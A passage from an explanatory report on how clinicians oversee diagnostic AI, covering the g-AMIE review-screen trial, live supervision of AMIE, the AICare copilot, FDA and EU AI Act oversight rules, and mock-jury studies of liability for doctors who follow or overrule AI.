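Google's researchers designed the review screen, which they call the "clinician cockpit", with ten outpatient physicians. Each physician spent an hour describing how they take over a patient from a colleague and sketching the screen they would want. All ten preferred the SOAP format because it matched their training, and all ten wanted ready access to the full conversation so that they could see what the AI had based its conclusions on. The physicians also wanted to be able to edit every part of the note.

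The finished screen has the main complaint across the top, the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the message to the patient on the right. Below the message, the physician can either approve it, with or without edits, or send a standard message asking the patient to have a follow-up consultation.

The cockpit therefore uses little progressive disclosure. It shows the summary and its source side by side, so the physician can see the evidence without clicking but has a lot of text to read. Seven physicians who had used the screen in the trial described its drawbacks in interviews. They found editing mentally demanding, partly because they felt that a note had to suit the patient, other clinicians and the billing department. The subjective section was often one long paragraph, and they wanted bullet points. The screen offered only two actions, and they wanted others, such as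 phoning the patient, ordering a test or arranging emergency care.

### The simulated trial

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement with patient actors and 60 written scenarios. The actors played each scenario three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians in the two comparison groups, 20 in each, were barred from giving individual advice. They wrote their own notes and messages. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed all the cases in the cockpit without knowing who had taken the history. Independent physicians then rated the results.

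| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Important warning signs covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
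| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

An AI judge built on the same Gemini model as g-AMIE scored the leading diagnoses, and its scores might have favoured g-AMIE for that reason. But the independent physicians also rated g-AMIE's diagnoses higher, so any such bias alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

In Google's own summary, *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, Stutz and Harris (2025) say that the trial probably underestimates clinicians considerably and does not show that g-AMIE is better than they are. Nobody had trained the clinicians for this workflow, which Google had designed around the strengths of an AI. Physicians learn to connect each question to a possible diagnosis and are used to telling patients what they think. Before any reviewer had approved the plan, one clinician told an actor that they would order blood tests. The reviewers had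 no special training either, so practice might improve their results too.

### What the review changed

The result more relevant to a hospital is that physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. By this measure, the physicians, like the weakest reviewer in the opening worked example, overturned good output more often than they corrected bad output. Their edits to the human clinicians' notes generally helped.

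The contrast probably arises partly because g-AMIE's diagnoses started at a higher level, which left them less room to improve and more room to get worse. Evaluators may also have marked down harmless edits. Reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's long notes by deleting its reasons for the diagnoses, which could lower the rating without changing the patient's care. Edits to the plans tended to worsen the choice of tests but improve the follow-up.

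g-AMIE's notes sometimes contained details that did not match the conversation, about as often as the human clinicians misremembered something. One note left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then gave a reason for thinking gallbladder inflammation less likely. Vedadi and colleagues found that reviewers consistently corrected such mistakes, which is encouraging for a screen that keeps the transcript beside the note.

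Reviewers had more trouble with errors of judgement. The independent physicians decided that reviewers had not edited g-AMIE's message appropriately in 43.3% of cases, which may include both errors they left in and changes they should not have made. Plans from every kind of consultation also tended to omit a needed move to more urgent care. In Vedadi and colleagues' example of the cockpit, the note never mentions that the patient might need hospital admission. Like the links in AI-written notes, the transcript does not help reviewers find such an omission, so they have to think about what the patient needs before accepting the plan.

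Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than conducting a whole consultation by text. But the consultation times came from an earlier study, and typing to a patient may well be slower than talking to one, so the saving over an ordinary appointment could be much smaller. Reviewers spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on the human clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer.

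The trial used the same screen throughout, so it cannot show whether the cockpit's layout helped, or whether reviewers would have done better by, for example, writing down their own diagnosis from the transcript before opening the AI's assessment. The software could require that order, which is a form of cognitive forcing, without changing g-AMIE.

### A physician watching live

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) used a different safeguard when they tested AMIE with 100 real patients at a Boston primary care practice. The patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version could tell patients about possible diagnoses, which it presented as topics to discuss with their clinician.

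A physician joined a video call and watched every chat on the patient's shared screen, with the physician's camera and microphone off. The physician had to stop the chat if there was an immediate risk of harm to anyone, if the AI seriously distressed the patient, if they saw potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors.

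No chat met the criteria for stopping. Supervisors made remarks to three patients: once to rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. With no stops in 100 chats, the true rate could still be about three in 100. The study excluded pregnant patients, patients with mental health complaints and anyone clinic staff had judged to need emergency care. Patients may also have behaved differently because they knew a doctor was watching.

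The supervisors each had only one chat to watch, which made problems easier to notice. They were like the volunteers in the 1990s cockpit experiments whose only task was monitoring. A hospital that asked one physician to watch six chats at once to save money might lose that advantage.

The appointment provided a second check, because a clinician met the patient and could ask the questions again. That clinician was supposed to have read AMIE's transcript and summary beforehand, but in 16 of 60 completed surveys, the clinician reported not having had a chance to. Research staff had to email the documents, so late delivery probably explains some of these cases. Other clinicians disliked receiving the documents outside their usual preparation time, because they had to review the same patient more than once. An appointment can go ahead with the summary unread, whereas g-AMIE's message cannot go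 out until a physician approves it. As with drafted replies, though, approval does not prove that the physician read the message closely.

Brodeur and colleagues chose not to give clinicians AMIE's internal reasoning, largely because it was too long to read before a visit. When they analysed it later, they found that AMIE's confidence rose during the chat whether or not its diagnosis was right, so giving clinicians the option to read the reasoning would probably have done little to help them spot AMIE's mistakes.

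### Live or delayed review

*Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) presents live supervision and delayed review as two possible arrangements. Nobody has compared them directly. The two studies differ in the version of AMIE, the patients, the advice the system could give and what happened after the chat.

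Delayed review makes better use of physicians' time than live supervision. A live supervisor has to stay for the whole chat, so the AI saves none of that physician's time, and the Boston clinic needed a second clinician for the appointment. Live supervision also requires the supervisor and patient to be available at the same time. Under delayed review, a physician can work through several cases when they have time.

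Delayed review also gives physicians more control over what patients are told. A live supervisor reads AMIE's reply when the patient does and can only correct it afterwards, whereas g-AMIE's patients should receive no individual advice until a physician has approved it.

The weakness of reviewing consultations afterwards is that urgent cases can be delayed. In one simulated chat, a woman described symptoms of possible internal bleeding, and g-AMIE ended the conversation by telling her to expect an email. If the reviewing physician did not open the case until that evening, a real patient might have spent the day at home with a bleeding ulcer. A physician supervising the chat live could have sent her to hospital at once.

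Some services fall between the two. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, whose replies a doctor must rate within 15 minutes. They also describe Therabot, a mental health chatbot that can pass a conversation to a human clinician within minutes. A similar rule for g-AMIE would leave routine cases in the queue and call a physician immediately when a patient mentioned a danger sign. It would protect only patients whose danger signs came up in the chat, and g-AMIE covered about two-thirds of those on the trial's checklists. (Vedadi and colleagues note that even a good clinician would not ask about all of them.)

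### AICare: checking a prediction against the record

Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, examined how individual physicians used the evidence on the screen, which the g-AMIE trial did not do. They studied AICare, which predicts whether patients on long-term dialysis will die within a year and whether women carrying more than one baby will give birth early, and has an interface for checking those predictions.

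AICare shows the patient's predicted risk as a curve across all their visits. A list beside the curve gives the measurements that most influenced the latest prediction, and selecting one adds its history to the curve. A clinician can therefore move from the prediction to the blood results behind it in a click or two. A language model summarises the findings, and a separate view compares the patient with others.

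Sixteen clinicians, including nurses and medical students, each judged five cases with AICare and five with a plain display of the same records. Their average NASA-TLX workload score fell from 47.5 without AICare to 41.6 with it, and their confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.7 out of 5. Zhu and colleagues compared accuracy for only eight of them, who made 25 correct judgements out of 40 (62.5%) without AICare and 29 out of 40 (72.5%) with it. That difference could easily be due to chance. The model alone was right in 80% of the cases.

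In screen recordings from 12 participants, the nine senior clinicians, who had more than five years' experience, inspected points on the risk curve an average of 2.1 times, compared with 0.6 times for the three juniors. The seniors also looked back and forth between past trends and current results more often (1.7 times against 0.4). With AICare, the seniors' average time per case rose from 114 to 132 seconds and the juniors' fell from 111 to 75, but neither change was statistically significant.

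Zhu and colleagues say that the seniors tested the AI's logic while the juniors used the AI to structure their own analysis, and they warn that juniors may accept its output too readily. The accuracy figures fit that warning. Correct judgements rose from 14 to 20 out of 25 among five seniors and fell from 11 to 9 out of 15 among three juniors. But a change of two judgements among three people is very weak evidence. The figures also combine cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong, so they can't be used to calculate an over-reliance rate. The larger mammography experiment, in which inexperienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions most often, is a better reason to worry about juniors.

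Workload reported on the questionnaire fell by about six points in both groups, even though the recordings suggest that seniors were checking more and juniors less. A hospital that relied on the questionnaire would miss this difference.

Senior clinicians caught some of AICare's errors because they could easily see the evidence. One chief physician noticed that the written summary listed digestive disease as a risk factor for a patient whose record showed none. Several participants found the charts cluttered, and AICare scored 64 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire.

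Zhu and colleagues recommend progressive disclosure to reduce the clutter. The first screen would show only the overall trend and the three most influential factors, and the rest would open on request or when the software detected an anomaly. They have not tested this version. It would suit seniors who already look for contrary evidence. But the juniors in the recordings opened little of the available detail, and hiding more of it could leave them with only the AI's summary. Opening the relevant detail automatically would help juniors more, if the software can detect when its own summary is doubtful.

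## Legal rules that depend on the clinician's check: the United States and the European Union

Developers have legal as well as practical reasons to show clinicians the evidence behind a recommendation. In the United States, doing so can help keep software from being regulated as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices and reviews many of them before they go on sale, but in 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a device.

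### The US exemption

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria that exempt software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
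4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The first criterion rules out software that reads mammograms, colonoscopy video or chest X-rays. Drug interaction warnings can qualify, and so can a program that uses symptoms and test results to suggest diagnoses to a doctor.

The fourth criterion makes the clinician's check part of the legal test. The FDA does not review exempt software, so the law relies on clinicians to catch errors that a regulator might otherwise have found before sale. But the criterion concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible, so a product can meet it even if few clinicians ever do the check.

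### How the FDA changed its guidance

The FDA's guidance on these criteria is not binding, but developers use it to decide whether they need the agency's permission to sell a product. The FDA replaced the 2022 version on 6 January 2026 and made a small correction on 29 January. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics had argued that the 2022 version imposed conditions with no basis in the statute. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that it was unusual for the FDA to make such large changes without first asking for public comment.

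The table compares the new text with the 2022 version of FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*.

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Bears on criteria 3 and 4, and is more likely with a single output | Bears on criterion 4, with no statement about single outputs |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail criteria 3 and 4 | Fail criterion 4 |
| Single recommendation | Fails criterion 3 | Fails criterion 3, but the FDA will not enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
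| Risk score for a disease | Fails criterion 3 | Can qualify for the same leniency |
| Description of the method | Summary of the logic or methods | Summary of the general approach, in detail suited to the user |
| Amount of information | No advice on overload | Most relevant information first, with more detail available |

The most important change concerns single recommendations. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA warned that a user who sees one answer is more likely to accept it without considering other information. The new version omits that warning. It allows software to recommend one antibiotic, for example, or to give one diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". In practice, the software will often determine which alternatives are improbable. If it wrongly excludes them, the doctor sees one wrong answer and no alternatives on the screen.

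The 2022 warning is plausible, but a list of diagnoses is not necessarily safer than a single one. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis at least twice as often when it came first in a list of five as when it was the only one the model gave.

Both versions treat urgent decisions as unsuitable for the exemption because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Under the 2026 version, software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease can escape enforcement, but it remains a regulated device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. A sepsis alarm is also a regulated device. This is sensible, but the FDA considers how urgent the decision is, not how much time the clinician has. A doctor with four minutes between patients may have no more time to check a routine recommendation than an urgent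 one.

Both versions recommend that the software identify the data it used, describe how the developer tested it, and point out missing or unexpected information about the patient. In one FDA example, a program uses the radiologist's written findings to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases, but it fails the fourth criterion because it does not show which information it used or which factors most influenced its recommendation. The new advice to put the most relevant information first is a form of progressive disclosure, which helps only clinicians who open the details.

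### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. *Article 14* of the Act requires developers to design these systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively. The developer can build safeguards into the product or specify measures for the hospital to carry out.

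The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for faults and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely. The system must enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article defines as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically. The article requires two people to confirm a result only for some biometric identification systems, so a single clinician can be enough in a hospital.

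Most AI-enabled medical devices fall within the high-risk rules, according to Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*. In general, a device is high-risk if an independent body must assess it before sale. Most software that reads scans or recommends treatment probably meets this condition. The Act also lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. A tool that only drafts visit notes may not be a medical device, and if it isn't, Article 14 probably doesn't apply to it.

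None of these duties is in force yet. The original deadlines for high-risk systems were in August 2026 and August 2027. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them, largely because the technical standards that developers need were late. The new deadlines are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The regulation also weakened a separate training duty. Developers and hospitals previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now have to take measures to support that understanding.

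Article 14 may never apply to medical devices in its present form. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform of device law that would exempt AI medical devices from the high-risk requirements, though the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* notes that the Commission could reintroduce specific ones later. Parliament and the member states declined to make this change in the July regulation, but the reform of device law is still under negotiation. In early December 2026, Parliament's health committee adopted a position that largely keeps the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

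### Does a duty on design answer the objection?

One objection to both sets of rules is that they assume people are more vigilant than they are. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute in Germany, says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying once somebody is looking over the AI's decisions. Participants in the complacency experiments missed failures despite instructions to supervise, which supports his view.

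Defenders of the rules can reply that they regulate the software's design rather than just telling clinicians to pay attention. Article 14 requires developers to make effective oversight possible, and the FDA's fourth criterion denies the exemption to software that doesn't let clinicians see the basis for its recommendations. This is better than relying on clinicians to stay vigilant, since the screen is one of the few things a developer can change.

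But the developer controls only some of the causes of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's division of responsibility between developers and the organisations that use their systems does not match those causes. For example, a developer can put the evidence beside a prediction, but the hospital decides how many patients a doctor sees in an hour.

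The reply also depends on what developers have to measure, and both rules are weak on this point. The FDA recommends that developers describe the studies that validated the software's recommendations. Such studies can show how often the software is right without showing how often clinicians notice that it is wrong. In both versions, the FDA adds that developers may need to test usability "in some cases". It sets no minimum share of errors that clinicians must catch.

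Article 14 sets no minimum either. A strict reading of "effectively" would require evidence that overseers find errors, but a developer could try to satisfy the clause on automation bias with a warning in the manual. Lyell and colleagues gave their students a similar warning, and it did not prevent the errors. The delayed technical standards may specify a test, and other parts of device law can require usability studies.

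Software can therefore meet the display requirements and still leave clinicians poorly protected. A prescribing system that gives a reason and a source for every alert should pass the fourth criterion, because a doctor can review the basis for each one. But when the software fails to flag a dangerous medicine, the doctor has no recommendation to review, and Lyell's students did worst in such cases. The FDA includes these omission errors in its definition of automation bias, but most of its advice on display concerns recommendations that do appear. Explanations can also fail when the output is visible, as they did in the Michigan experiment.

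Regulators could ask developers to test clinicians' checking directly. A developer would give clinicians cases in which the software was right, was wrong or missed a problem, and compare their decisions with those of clinicians working without it. The results would show both over-reliance and under-reliance. Errors are more common in such tests than in practice, and people may behave differently with real patients. But the tests need not be large, since Biro and colleagues found a serious checking problem in a study that used 20 physicians and four planted errors.

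### What mock juries think of doctors who overrule AI

When a patient is harmed, a court may have to decide whether the doctor checked the AI's output well enough. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI says that clinicians and their employers remain liable in most US states when they use an AI tool. Few real cases have reached a verdict, so researchers have studied how members of the public judge hypothetical ones.

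Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 participants read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a patient's brain. When the case did not mention AI, just over 56% sided with the patient. That share was 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. Disagreeing with the AI hurt the radiologist similarly in a second case, about a missed lung cancer.

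A 2026 experiment by the same group tested whether the order of work matters. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 participants read one of two versions of the brain case. In both, the AI flagged the scan as abnormal and the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist who looked once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who looked twice.

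This gives hospitals a legal reason to have doctors answer first, even where the effect on accuracy is small. However, the experiment changed the number of readings and whether one came before the AI's result at the same time. Jurors may have given credit for the extra effort, in which case two readings after the AI's flag would have worked as well.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) examined how people in the US and Germany judge a doctor's treatment decision after the doctor has received AI advice. In the US, lay juries usually decide whether a doctor was negligent, while German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The analysis included 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors, surveyed in 2023 and 2024. Each read about a cancer patient who was harmed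 after receiving either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy. An AI had recommended one of the two doses, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7.

The table arranges the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
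| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Other dose | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Non-standard | Same dose | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard | Other dose | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The article prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an apparent misprint.)

Every group gave a higher average rating when the AI had recommended the dose the doctor chose, whether or not that dose was standard. Among US adults, the AI's support raised the average rating by 0.42 points for either dose, more than the 0.29 points for choosing the standard dose. In Germany, the difference was small enough to be due to chance among doctors for the standard dose and among other adults for the non-standard dose. The AI's support raised German doctors' ratings more when a colleague had chosen the non-standard dose than when the colleague had chosen the standard one.

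The effect may be shrinking. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer ran the original US experiment in March 2020 and reported it in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Their averages imply that the AI's support then added 1.22 points for either dose. They predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as the technology became more common. The later figure is about a third as large, although differences between the samples could explain part of the drop.

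All these participants read short summaries, whereas real jurors hear from experts on both sides and discuss the case. Most claims also settle before trial. The ratings measure reasonableness, so a difference of 0.42 points may not change many verdicts.

### How liability can push doctors to agree

Even a modest legal risk can change what doctors do, because agreeing with an AI's alarm often carries little legal risk for them. In a hypothetical example, an AI flags 100 scans that a radiologist considers normal, and it is right about two of them. If the radiologist orders a further test for all 100 patients, 98 are tested unnecessarily, but none is likely to sue. If the radiologist trusts their own judgement, two patients have a missed condition and a record showing that the AI flagged it. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, says that radiologists have an incentive not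 to disagree with the AI because being wrong "will be used against you".

This pressure could sometimes help patients. In Penda's clinics, clinicians often failed to act on sound advice, and fear of a lawsuit might have persuaded some of them to follow it. But the pressure applies whether or not the advice is good. It also gives doctors little reason to search harder when the AI finds nothing, since mock jurors were no harsher on a radiologist who missed the bleed along with the AI than on one who missed it working without AI. The legal incentive to check is therefore weakest for omission errors, which are already hard to catch.

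Telling jurors how often the AI makes mistakes may reduce the pressure. In the 2025 experiment, when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, the share of participants who sided with the patient fell from half to a third when they were told how often the AI's "normal" results were wrong. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that disclosing the AI's error rates also helped radiologists who had disagreed with it.

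In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws that would require AI companies to disclose performance data and carry liability insurance. According to Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Docs' AI angst*, the association also wants hospitals to be responsible for harmful errors by AI products they require doctors to use, and wants legal protection for doctors who use AI as intended. If that protection were worded to cover doctors who followed wrong advice but not those who overruled the AI for good reasons, it would give doctors another reason to agree with the AI.
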